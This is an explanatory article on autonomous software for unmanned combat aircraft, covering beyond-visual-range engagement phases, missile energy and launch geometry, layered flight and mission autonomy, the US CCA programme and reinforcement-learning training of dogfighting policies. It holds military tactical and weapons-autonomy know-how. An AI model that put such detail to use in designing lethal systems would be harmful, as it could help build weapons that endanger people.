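# Air-to-air autonomy for unmanned combat aircraft and the coordination of groups of drones

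## Air combat and the unmanned aircraft built for it

Air-to-air combat is fighting between aircraft in flight. Until recently every fighter carried a pilot, who flew it, watched the sensors and decided when to shoot. An unmanned combat aircraft has nobody on board but can carry weapons, and unlike a missile it returns and flies again. The US Air Force is buying such aircraft through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which pairs them with crewed fighters. In June 2026 it awarded contracts for the aircraft and for the software that chooses their tactics (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). It now plans to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). One of the designs has already fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target (Stassis, 1 December 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes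 first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

What the software has to do depends on what happens in a fight.

### One engagement, step by step

Air forces divide air combat into fights within visual range, where pilots can see each other, and fights beyond visual range, where they depend on sensors and guided missiles. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, by the US think tank analyst Stillion (2015), puts the boundary at about 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) for a pilot with no cue about where to look, because sharp central vision covers a cone only some 2 degrees wide. Stillion also compiled more than 1,450 air-to-air victories from 1965 onwards. Over that period, heat-seeking missiles displaced guns and were then displaced by long-range missiles, which account for most of the recent kills.

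Golan (2015) fairly objects that a pilot can fire a long-range missile at a target already in plain sight, and that the database does not separate those shots from the rest. The database also accepts the victory claims of the Iran–Iraq War as they stand. The figures may therefore overstate how far apart the aircraft were. For software, they matter less than the more modest claim that a modern fight usually begins beyond visual range, even if it ends closer, and that the opening is often critical. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) also makes this claim.

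An engagement can begin with a blue fighter guarding an area of sky as a red one approaches. Dantas and colleagues, who proposed a software pilot for a Brazilian Air Force simulator, gave it six tactics to choose from, which cover the engagement fairly well. Blue starts on *combat air patrol*, flying a set pattern around one place while its radar searches. When the radar detects an object, blue has to establish what it is, by electronic interrogation or with help from other aircraft, before its rules allow a shot. Then it *commits*, that is, turns to engage. The two aircraft then compete for position. Blue climbs, speeds up and chooses a side to approach from, and it has to revise all this whenever red turns.

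Once red comes within reach, blue may *fire*. At long range the missile's small seeker cannot yet find the target, so blue must keep tracking red and guide the missile until the seeker takes over, a task that pilots call *support*. During support, blue must keep red in its radar's field of view, so it cannot simply turn round and leave, even though red may have fired as well.

Red probably cannot see the missile. *BVR Gym* (2024), a paper on a training simulator for this kind of combat, explains that a missile is too small for radar to detect at long distance, and that a pilot may have to infer the launch from a flash or from a warning sensor that picks up the flash. Red then has to *break*, which means making a sudden defensive manoeuvre. Pilots mostly keep such manoeuvres simple, since a violent turn loses speed that the aircraft will soon need. The remaining tactic is to *abort*, which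 means moving away from the threat. Pilots abort when they are out of missiles, short of fuel or badly placed. They have to decide while escape is still possible, because it is too late to turn away once a faster opponent is close behind. If every missile has missed, the two sides may turn back and begin again.

*Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation* (Burgin and Sidor, 1988) describes a simulation that divided this sequence into seven phases, from "no threat detected" to disengagement. Its users had to specify tactics in every phase for position, gathering information and denying information to the other side. The last two can conflict, because a radar that searches also reveals the aircraft carrying it.

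Within visual range, much of this no longer applies. Both pilots know where the opponent is, and each tries to turn inside the other without losing too much speed. A fixed gun fires where the nose points. In tests of the program that Burgin and Sidor worked on, NASA counted an aircraft as in a firing position when the target was within 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) and 10 degrees of its nose, and the aircraft was no more than 60 degrees off the target's tail. The program made a new tactical decision every 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Beyond visual range, decisions can come more slowly, but they rely on poorer information, and a missile can't be recalled after launch.

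### Why speed, height and geometry decide whether a missile arrives

The motor of an air-to-air missile burns for only part of the flight. After that the missile coasts, and air resistance eats its speed. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, a simulator for training software pilots, calculate the drag D with the standard formula:

D = ½ · ρ(h) · V² · C(M) · S

Here ρ(h) is the density of the air at height h, V the missile's speed, S a reference area, and C(M) a drag coefficient that changes with the Mach number M, the missile's speed divided by the speed of sound. If the coefficient stays the same, doubling the speed quadruples the drag. At 10 kilometres the air is only about a third as dense as at sea level, so the same missile coasts much farther there than near the ground.

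A missile also gets energy from the height and speed of the aircraft that launches it. Pilots and engineers combine the two as *specific energy*, h + V²/2g, where h is height, V is speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. At 300 metres per second, an aircraft's speed is equivalent to about 4,600 metres of extra height. The aircraft can dive to turn height into speed or climb to turn speed into height, but every hard turn reduces the total. Blue climbed and accelerated before it fired to give its missile more energy.

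A missile can be launched from farther away at an approaching target than at a fleeing one. In an example with invented round numbers, a missile that averages 900 metres per second for 40 seconds covers 36 kilometres. A target flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second covers another 12, so the missile can be launched from 48 kilometres away. If the target is flying directly away at the same speed, the launch has to be within 24 kilometres. The real gap is wider because the missile slows down in flight and, in a chase, must still be faster than the target at the end. Burgin and Sidor give the head-on range as typically four to five times the range from behind.

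The target may also turn just as the missile leaves, which extends the region from which a launch can succeed on the side it turns towards and shrinks it on the other. Burgin and Sidor noted that none of the combat models they surveyed appeared to account for this effect in their firing decisions, though it was large. A quoted missile range is therefore partly a guess about what the opponent will do next, as is the *kill probability*, the estimated chance that one weapon destroys one target under given conditions. A long-range shot may force the opponent to turn but leaves it room to escape. Escape is harder from a short-range shot, but blue has to survive long enough to take it.

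### Kinds of aircraft and degrees of autonomy

People use "drone" for machines with little in common. Some small drones fly only once, such as attack drones that dive into targets on the ground and interceptors that destroy other drones by ramming them. These are closer to slow, cheap missiles than to fighters. Their designers can leave out the landing gear, the long-lived engine and every stage of the engagement described above that follows the attack. A reusable unmanned combat aircraft needs all of these. Its software has to balance the value of a shot against the risk of losing the aircraft, keep enough fuel to get home and determine when to leave the fight.

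Reusable combat drones can still be easy to maintain and built in large numbers. Aerospace America (2026), reporting from an aviation conference, describes how a single maintainer prepared Fury, Anduril's collaborative combat aircraft, for its next mission after a sortie. Anduril has sized its factory to build up to 150 aircraft a year. The US Air Force hopes such numbers will restore an advantage it believes its adversaries have eroded.

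Either people or software can fly an unmanned aircraft. Under *remote control*, a crew on the ground flies it over a radio link, as crews do with the MQ-9, the American reconnaissance and strike drone. This works poorly in a turning fight, because the delay makes the crew's picture out of date, and it fails if the link is lost. *Flight autonomy* is software that keeps the aircraft stable and takes it where someone tells it to go. *Mission autonomy* is software that chooses tactics, such as where to go, which target to pursue and when to defend.

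A Fury flight in February 2026 showed the division between flight autonomy and mission autonomy. According to Aerospace America, flight autonomy took the aircraft to its test airspace, where Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy software, took control. After Hivemind had flown a set of test tasks, Anduril's own mission autonomy took over and flew the same ones. Anduril's chief engineer for the international version said the company had deliberately avoided putting "a stick and throttle in a box". The human tells the aircraft what to achieve and leaves the flying to the software.

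Mission autonomy does not by itself include permission to kill. Officers at the same conference said that operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the weapon. They also said that the software in their test flights needs approval before taking even a simulated shot.

### Policies, rewards and simulated practice

Engineers can write mission autonomy as rules or train it. Training produces a *policy*, which turns what the aircraft observes into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers. In Sun and Tan's simulator, an observation is a table in which each aircraft or missile has a row of 40 numbers, including its position, speed and side. For each action, the policy chooses changes in heading, height and speed, and whether to fire. These choices have 15, 15, 9 and 2 options respectively, so the policy picks one of 4,050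 combinations every 0.4 seconds. Conventional flight controls then move the rudder and other parts of the aircraft.

*Reinforcement learning* improves the policy by having it try actions and receive a numerical *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The designer has to choose the reward, and a simple formula can leave out things that matter. In one exercise in *BVR Gym*, the aircraft has to dodge a missile. The reward is zero if the missile hits, and otherwise equals the smallest distance between the two. This is clear and easy to compute, but a policy can score well and still finish low, slow and unable to continue the fight, because the reward depends only on how far away the missile stayed. Rewards also come late. A launch in the first minute may decide which aircraft are still flying in the third, and the algorithm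 has to work out which of several hundred decisions led to that outcome.

The policy must also act under *partial observation*, meaning without some of the information that matters. The standard example is Red's unseen missile. Unlike a chess program, which has the full board position, a policy fighting beyond visual range has only some radar tracks, some of them old, and has to allow for what might be missing.

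Training takes a very large number of fights, most of the early ones lost, so it happens in simulation. On one desktop processor, Sun and Tan's program simulates about 104 seconds of one-against-one combat per second of real time, and about 22 seconds with ten aircraft on each side. The policy learns to win in the simulator, even where the simulated missiles, radars or opponents differ from real ones.

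### From written rules to learned pilots

One of the first software pilots, the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML), came about because NASA's Langley Research Center wanted an opponent that flew the same way every time for its two-pilot combat simulator. Development began in 1969. *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) describes how AML chose its manoeuvres. It projected the opponent's path a few seconds ahead from three past positions, worked out where each of several trial manoeuvres would put its own aircraft, and scored the results with fifteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent was in front of it and whether it was out of the opponent's sight. It then chose the manoeuvre with the highest score. Each question could carry its own weight, but the developers usually set them all to one. In December 1973 an earlier version, with twelve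 questions, fought a Navy pilot who had flown some 150 missions over Vietnam, and had nine wins, four losses and two draws. Against a NASA engineer with long practice in the simulator, it had ten wins, three losses and one draw. These scores somewhat overstate its performance, because a "win" meant more time in an advantageous position, not a kill, and in five of the fifteen runs against the Navy pilot the human's aircraft had gone into a spin. Still, *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations* (Hankins, 1979) found that two versions "competed extremely well" against highly trained US fighter pilots.

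However, McManus and Goodrich (1989), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Programming Techniques to Tactical Guidance*, observed that when AML was losing, it would often give the opponent clear shots while moving to a better position, and would have been shot down before it could benefit. Their own program first judged the situation and then switched to a mode, such as aggressive or evasive, with its own weights. From nine starting positions that tended to favor the opponent, it shot down 1.5 aircraft for each one it lost, compared with 0.75 when AML flew both sides. Rule-based pilots could also work on a large scale. TacAir-Soar, described by Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour simulated exercise in 1997. But someone had to write every rule these pilots followed. The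 MIT thesis *Real-time maneuvering decisions for autonomous air combat* and its journal counterpart, McGrew and colleagues (2010), *Air-Combat Strategy Using Approximate Dynamic Programming*, describe a method in which the computer works out the policy instead, by estimating how good each situation is from the situations that could follow it. The policy flew very small aircraft in an indoor laboratory. Ten years later, in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a trained neural network beat an experienced fighter pilot in simulation.

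Those trials were still close-range duels with the opponent in view. The *AIR* programme (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aims to have several aircraft fight together beyond visual range. It takes on problems that DARPA says were previously avoided, including real sensors, larger engagements, uncertain knowledge of both sides, and deception. This raises three questions: what autonomy requires when software handles the whole engagement, from detection to departure; whether a group of such aircraft could coordinate better than human crews, who have to talk to each other while watching their own instruments; and whether a commander can rely on the result when an opponent is trying to defeat it. The last question can't be settled by counting wins, since AML beat a Navy pilot and then lost to a program whose developers had closely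 studied how it made decisions.

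## The layers of software that fly the aircraft and choose its tactics

Developers divide the work of an engagement among layers of software, and each layer turns a broad instruction into a narrower one for the layer below. The top layer works from a goal, such as keeping enemy aircraft out of an area of sky. The bottom layer moves the *control surfaces*, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. The goal can stay the same for an hour, but the control surfaces need correcting many times a second.

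### One decision, from the goal to the control surfaces

A person sets the goal. A fighter pilot directing a CCA enters a command on a tablet, and a data link carries it to the drone's mission autonomy, which reports back what it is doing. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit works out how to use these aircraft, described this arrangement on an Air Force panel, transcribed in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). This layer runs only when the person gives a new command.

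Mission autonomy software chooses a tactic based on the goal, radar tracks, fuel and remaining missiles. For example, after firing at red, blue might turn partly away so that the two aircraft close more slowly while blue's radar still has red in view. The software has to express that turn as a heading, an altitude and a speed.

Sun and Tan's simulator, BVR Sim, has no commander. The reward serves as the goal, and one policy both chooses the tactic and turns it into commands. Every 0.4 seconds the policy takes in a table of aircraft and missiles and picks a change of up to 45 degrees in heading, 80 metres in height and 80 metres per second in speed, in either direction. The options are evenly spaced, in steps of about 6 degrees, 11 metres and 20 metres per second, and include no change. The policy also decides whether to fire, but ordinary code in the simulator picks the target and the missile,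 provided that the radar has a track and a suitable missile is left.

The *flight controller* converts the three requested changes into positions for the throttle and control surfaces. For blue's turn, the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft to one side, the elevator on the tail pulls the nose round, and more throttle makes up for lost speed. The simulator then calculates how the aircraft moves in steps of at most 0.02 seconds, so there are at least 20 steps per decision. At 300 metres per second, blue travels 120 metres between decisions and at most 6 metres per step.

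One network could in principle both choose the tactics and move the control surfaces, but it would first have to learn to keep the aircraft in the air. It would also have to make many more decisions. A three-minute fight contains 450 decisions at one every 0.4 seconds and 9,000 at one every 0.02 seconds, which would make it much harder to tell which ones led to a win.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of buying CCAs, told the AFA panel that flight autonomy is closely coupled to safety-critical software. On a real aircraft, keeping mission autonomy separate from flight autonomy also lets a company change the tactics without proving again that the aircraft flies safely. Engineers can add mission autonomy to an existing aircraft too, as the Air Force is doing with its VENOM kit for the F-16.

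Even with fewer decisions, training gets slower as teams grow. The faster of BVR Sim's two versions slows from 104 times real time with one aircraft on each side to 57 times with two, 35 with four and 17 with eight. The average with ten a side was slightly higher, but the repeated runs varied too much for the difference to mean much. The slower version, which is easier to modify, falls from about 38 times real time to little more than 3. Sun and Tan trained pairs of aircraft for about 22.5 million steps. At the measured speeds, one copy of the faster version would take about 44 hours to simulate that many steps with two aircraft a side and about six days with eight, not counting the time to adjust the network. Developers can shorten this by running many copies at once, but they have to pay for the computers.

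### Whether tactics carry over to another aircraft

A policy that commands only headings, heights and speeds should work on any aircraft whose controller can achieve them. Sun and Tan tested this by training a policy on a simulated F-16, then having it fly five types of fighter, without further training, against a fixed, rule-based opponent. It fought 960 one-against-one engagements in each type with a flight controller set up for that type, and another 960 with the F-16's controller settings. For comparison, they tested a policy trained on all five types and a set of scripted rules. The table gives the percentage of fights won.

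| Aircraft | Trained on F-16, matched controller | Trained on F-16, F-16 controller settings | Trained on all five, matched controller | Scripted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 | 8.8 |
| Mean without the F-16 | 45.5 | 13.2 | 52.7 | 17.1 |

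On the four unfamiliar aircraft, the policy won 45.5% of its fights with matched controllers and 13.2% without them. The scripted rules won 17.1%. In the F-22, the policy won four fights in five with a matched controller and none without one. The tactics carried over only when the controller suited the aircraft, so each new type still needs a controller built and tuned for it.

Results also varied widely around the average. The scripted rules, like the policy, did best in the F-22, which suggests that part of the policy's success there came from the aircraft. The published figures cover only wins, and the simulator also records draws, so a 45.5% win rate doesn't necessarily mean that the policy lost most of its fights.

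Training on all five types raised the mean win rate for the other four aircraft to 52.7%. The win rate in the F-16, which both policies had trained on, rose by even more, so varied training may have produced a better policy overall, rather than just making it familiar with the other four aircraft. Only the experiment's totals are available, and they don't show how much the result would change if the policy were trained again. The experiment supports portability within one simulator and against one opponent, not between real aircraft in combat.

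### Rules, behaviour trees and learned policies

Mission autonomy can use scripted rules instead of a trained network. Scripted rules are repeatable, as NASA wanted AML to be, and an engineer can read them to see why the aircraft turned. The rules in the table did worse than the learned policy on every aircraft with a matched controller. This is weak evidence against rules in general, because the comparison included only one set of rules and the policy was tested on the same task it had trained for.

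Long lists of rules become hard to manage, since a new rule can conflict with an old one. A *behaviour tree* arranges the rules into branches in order of priority. The program repeatedly checks the branches, starting with the most urgent. For example, it may check first for a nearby collision, then for an incoming missile, then for low fuel. The first branch that applies takes control, and if none does, the aircraft continues its patrol. Engineers can rewrite one branch without changing the others.

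They can also replace part of the tree with a learned policy. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, did this with policies trained in two-against-two fights in the Brazilian Air Force's simulator. The learned policy replaced only the node that handles the engagement. It received relative angles, distances and speeds, and returned a heading and an airspeed, which the aircraft held for about five seconds to avoid switching back and forth between manoeuvres. The branches for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats, returning to base, patrolling and flying in formation stayed the same.

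Dantas and colleagues argue that this kept the system open to inspection. An engineer can see which branch was in control when something went wrong, though not why the policy preferred one heading to another. The argument is plausible, but they did not compare the design with a policy that controlled everything. The handover from the learned part to the written part is also a weakness. A training fight ended as soon as a more urgent branch took over, so the reward did not depend on what happened next. A policy could score well and then leave the aircraft where the threat branch could not save it. The design has also not been tested in a realistic fight, because the simulated aircraft stayed at one height and faced opponents that did not adapt.

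Companies also assemble mission autonomy from parts. In a flight described in a company release carried by Defence Online, a General Atomics drone used software from the firm SSCI. General Atomics contributed two skills it had developed with reinforcement learning, one for pairing weapons with targets and one for electronic warfare. Each skill started when called, like a play in American football.

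The more of the tactics a network handles, the harder it is to find out after a flight why the aircraft acted as it did. Jensen wants to be able to ask a large language model why the autonomy did something at a certain time and place, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Developers are still working on this. A language model can give a convincing reason that played no part in the decision, so someone would have to check its answers against the flight data.

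### A common interface for mission autonomy

One company may make the aircraft and another its mission autonomy. The US government's standard for connecting the two is the *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture* (A-GRA). The slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) show the aircraft maker supplying flight autonomy and a software company supplying mission autonomy, both compliant with A-GRA, and the aircraft maker integrating them. The Air Force wants to avoid *vendor lock*, in which only the original supplier can change a system. It also wants to update tactics often without reassessing whether the aircraft is safe to fly.

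The June 2026 contracts follow this division. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies that may sell it mission autonomy, all of which must comply with A-GRA. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing to become the main supplier, which the Air Force plans to choose by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets its operators' needs.

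Sources differ on how quickly software can be moved from one aircraft to another. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the government's web page on the standard, promises that this will take hours instead of months. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that preparing its software for a new aircraft takes weeks. Both may be right if the hours refer to loading software onto an aircraft that engineers have already prepared for it.

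The CCAs flew without mission autonomy at first. Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury made its first flight in October 2025. The company told Janes (2025) that an operator launched and supervised the aircraft but did not steer it. In February 2026 General Atomics' YFQ-42A became the first CCA to fly under mission autonomy, using Collins Aerospace's Sidekick. The aircraft's maker, GA-ASI (2026), reports that an operator on the ground switched on the autonomy and sent commands for more than four hours, and that the aircraft carried them out accurately. The flight is good evidence that commands can pass through both layers, but it was a weak test of tactics because a person was deciding what to do next.

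On 24 February, control of a YFQ-44A passed in flight from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's own software, Lattice. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) places the flight over the Mojave Desert, but Aerospace America places it in the test airspace of Eglin Air Force Base. Engineers had first tested the software in simulation and then with hardware in the loop, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Hivemind's tasks included accepting mission changes during the flight and what Shield AI called "initial operational behaviors".

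In 2025, General Atomics' MQ-20, an older drone that often stands in for a CCA, had already switched between the company's own software and Hivemind in the air. The 2026 flight did the same on an aircraft that the Air Force was about to buy. It may also have helped Anduril commercially. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* noted that the Air Force was not then considering Lattice for the first batch of CCAs, but four months later Anduril was one of the three companies competing to supply the software.

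The switch showed that two programs can fly one aircraft. Sun and Tan tested the reverse, one policy on several aircraft, for which the evidence from real flights is harder to judge. By February 2026, Hivemind had flown target drones, a helicopter and the MQ-20, but it had flown the YFQ-42A only in simulation. In one demonstration for the US Navy, which is also adopting A-GRA, two target drones under Hivemind defended patrol areas against simulated aircraft (NAVAIR, 2026). Such flights show that the software can control different aircraft, but they don't measure how well the same tactics work on each, as win rates do in a simulator.

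Switching software between test tasks is also easier than switching it during a fight. If blue changed software while supporting a missile, the new program would need data showing that the missile was in the air and which aircraft it was chasing.

### Where the layers fail

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, and test flights stopped until 21 May. GA-ASI's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design for this aircraft.

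A flight controller needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to calculate how sharply the aircraft will respond to the elevator. If these values are wrong, even a sensible command from the tactics software can produce a dangerous movement. The simulated F-22 that never won with the F-16's settings had the same kind of mismatch between settings and aircraft. Separate layers can protect flight autonomy from a fault in the tactics software, but even good tactics cannot make up for flight autonomy that is itself faulty.

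Delay also causes problems. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 300 metres per second, come 240 metres closer in 0.4 seconds and 3 kilometres closer in the five seconds for which the Brazilian policy holds a command. The behaviour tree reduces that risk because its threat branch can interrupt the command. On real aircraft, processing sensor data and passing messages between computers add further delay, and the companies' announcements of the February flights give no figures for it. A policy trained without this delay may turn too late and then overcorrect.

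A common standard doesn't necessarily remove the problem. The U.S. Air Force's related *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) defines messages between military systems but leaves the hardware and the means of transmission to each programme. Two systems could both comply and still deliver the same command after different delays. Major Trent McMullen, who helps to run the Air Force's autonomy tests at Eglin, told the conference covered by Aerospace America that connecting AI agents to older hardware and data links had been harder than creating them.

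Mission autonomy can also command manoeuvres that the aircraft cannot perform. In BVR Sim, completing the largest speed change before the next decision would require an acceleration of about 20 times gravity. A fighter at 300 metres per second in a level turn at nine times gravity changes its heading by only about 7 degrees in that time, far short of the 45 that the policy can command. A large command therefore amounts to turning as hard as possible, and the result depends on the controller. The policy learns from those results, so it probably adapts to the behaviour of one controller while learning tactics. This may partly explain why the wrong settings did so much damage.

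A real aircraft's limits also change during a flight. The aircraft turns less tightly when it is heavy with fuel and missiles, or high in thin air. Even if the flight autonomy is unchanged, new tactics software can send it combinations of commands that nobody has tested. A safety monitor can block some of the dangerous ones, but mission autonomy also needs current data on the aircraft's limits, or it may plan an escape that the aircraft cannot fly.

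## How one aircraft is trained to fight, from simulator to flight

With reinforcement learning, a policy learns to fight in simulation against opponents that get stronger as it improves. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) describe how they used this method to train Lockheed Martin's entry in the 2020 contest of simulated dogfights.

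### One step of training

The simulator modeled two F-16s armed only with guns. Fifty times a second, the policy received the height, speed, tilt and rotation of both aircraft, and set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. These settings went through the F-16's flight control system, which keeps the aircraft stable, so the policy controlled the aircraft roughly as a pilot does with a stick, pedals and throttle. A fight could last 300 seconds, or 15,000 decisions.

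The organisers counted a hit whenever one aircraft held the other in a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 900 metres). The damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so it fell from 1 at the closest range to zero at the farthest. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or it sank to 1,000 feet. An untrained policy almost never points that accurately, and it can't learn if it never earns a reward. Pope and colleagues therefore used *reward shaping*, adding smaller rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to a hit, such as pointing closer to the opponent.

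To adjust the policy, the algorithm uses a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. After each step it moves the critic's estimate towards a target y:

y = r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′ | s′)]

Here r is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's estimate for the next situation s′ and the next action a′. The discount γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. In the last term, π(a′ | s′) is how likely the policy is to choose that action, and α sets the term's weight. This term favours unlikely actions, so the policy keeps trying new ones.

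Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 1 and the critic's estimate for the next step is 80. Without the last term, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 80, or 80.2. If the critic's estimate for the current step was 70, the algorithm raises it toward 80.2. The algorithm then increases the probability of actions that the critic rates highly. It also stores up to 5 million past steps and reuses them for training.

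At 50 decisions a second, a discount of 0.99 per decision reduces a reward one second away to 61% of its value and a reward five seconds away to 8%, so training does little to encourage planning far ahead. Lockheed's entry had three policies trained this way, each with its own reward, and a fourth, the *policy selector*, that chose among them ten times a second. Because the selector made fewer decisions per second, a reward five seconds away kept 61% of its value. The three lower policies took up to a month each to train and the selector up to a week, on a rented computer that could run 21 simulators at once.

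### What a reward for position teaches

One of the three lower policies tried to get behind its opponent and stay there, in what pilots call the *control zone*. Part of its reward depended only on position:

r = (θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1, where S(φ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−18(φ − ½)))

The *track angle* θ lies between the direction of blue's nose and the line from blue to red. The *adverse angle* φ lies between the direction of red's tail and the line from red to blue. The formula uses both as fractions of 180 degrees. S works as a soft switch, close to 0 when blue is behind red and close to 1 when blue is in front. The formula gives these values:

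| Situation | Track angle | Adverse angle | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue behind red, pointing at it | 0° | 0° | +1.00 |
| Blue behind red, pointing 45° away from it | 45° | 0° | +0.75 |
| Blue beside red, pointing at it | 0° | 90° | 0.00 |
| Blue beside red, pointing away | 180° | 90° | −0.50 |
| Nose to nose | 0° | 180° | −1.00 |
| Blue in front of red, pointing away | 180° | 180° | −1.00 |

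This part of the reward penalizes meeting red nose to nose as heavily as having red on one's tail, so it discourages head-on attacks. For the other two policies, Pope and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that depended only on the track angle, and those policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

A shaped reward can also teach the wrong habit. If the position formula were the whole reward, following red perfectly forever would give a total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Shooting red down would end the fight and stop the reward, so the policy would learn to keep following red without shooting it down.

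A similar fault appeared in Lockheed's entry. Fights often ended soon after the first hit, so the developers gave the training aircraft ten times the normal health to let the two shooting policies practice more at close range. They also left the opponent's health out of the observations and the reward. In the final, the software broke off its attacks inside about 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, even when one more hit might have won the fight. Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health led it to favor future position over immediate damage, and conclude that they had inadvertently trained it to give up fights it had nearly won.

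Reward shaping still seems to have been worth the effort. In 300 test fights, a version whose selector was rewarded only for scoring and avoiding hits won 91 more than it lost. Two versions with the same three lower policies, but with extra reward terms for pointing and height, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. These two had also trained from a different mix of starting positions, so the extra terms may not explain the whole gap. The scores are also not very steady, since one more day of training raised another version's margin from 116 to 134.

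### Stronger opponents, and why self-play can go backwards

A beginner that meets an expert loses every fight in much the same way and learns little, so a *curriculum* starts with easier tasks. Lockheed's policies first fought simple scripted opponents. Once they won more often than they lost, the developers added earlier versions of the software and imitations of rival entries. There were thirty opponents, besides the current policy. The training program more often picked those that were hardest to beat, but it gave every opponent at least 0.2% of the fights and none more than 11.7%.

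*Self-play*, in which a policy fights copies or earlier versions of itself, supplies opponents that improve along with it. But the two sides can cycle through the same tactics, each beating the latest version of the other without improving overall. Suppose an evader always breaks left, and its pursuer learns to expect this. The evader switches to the right, the pursuer adapts and gradually loses its answer to a left turn, and soon breaking left works again.

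In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in a chase between two small quadrotors (four-rotor drones). The pursuer tried to keep the evader within 3 metres and inside a field of view 60 degrees wide and high, and the evader tried to get out of it. In simple self-play, where the newest pursuer always met the newest evader, the final pursuers kept their current opponents in view for 91% and 79% of the time in two training runs. But the pursuers got worse against an evader saved at update 10,000. Between that update and the end of training, about 20,000 updates later, the share of time they kept it in view fell from 73% to 54% in one run and from 71% to 43% in the other. The evaders improved at first, then got worse. A simple scripted pursuer kept them in view for 9.5% of the time at the start, 4% after 2,000 updates and 12% at the end.

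The usual remedy is to keep old opponents in the training. *Fictitious self-play* draws them at random from a stored collection, and *prioritised* fictitious self-play draws more of those that the current policy fails against. Tang and colleagues gave simple self-play and these two methods the same amount of practice, about two years of simulated flight for each role. The remedy worked against the scripted pursuer, which kept evaders in view 12% of the time after simple self-play, 6% after fictitious self-play and 5% after the prioritised version.

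Against other trained opponents, though, simple self-play had the best average in both roles, but prioritised draws produced the better pursuers against two of the three groups of evaders. Each method had only two training runs, and some of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so the ranking could easily change. The evidence for forgetting is stronger, because both pursuers became much worse against the old evader. A policy's record against its current training opponent is therefore a poor guide to how good it is. Developers also train against a population of opponents to make a policy harder to exploit.

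### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to bring more developers into its *Air Combat Evolution* (ACE) programme, which was meant to automate dogfighting and build pilots' trust in the result. Eight teams spent less than a year preparing software for a simulated F-16, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The teams ranged from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, and their methods ranged from written rules to neural networks that learned everything. In the final event, from 18 to 20 August 2020, the teams' software fought programs from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, then competed against each other. The top four teams advanced to a knockout round.

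Heron Systems won. The company had just 30 employees, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020). Its program then beat a human pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Lockheed's runner-up also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one exceptional program.

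Both programs had information that no pilot gets in combat. The simulator gave them the opponent's exact position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation, with no sensor errors, even when the opponent was behind them. A change in the roll rate can reveal a turn just as it begins. The human wore a virtual-reality headset. An icon showed him the opponent's direction when it was out of view, and a display gave the distance and track angle, but he still had to work out from the picture what the other aircraft was about to do. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called Heron's aim "superhuman" but warned that the simulation was far from real F-16 training.

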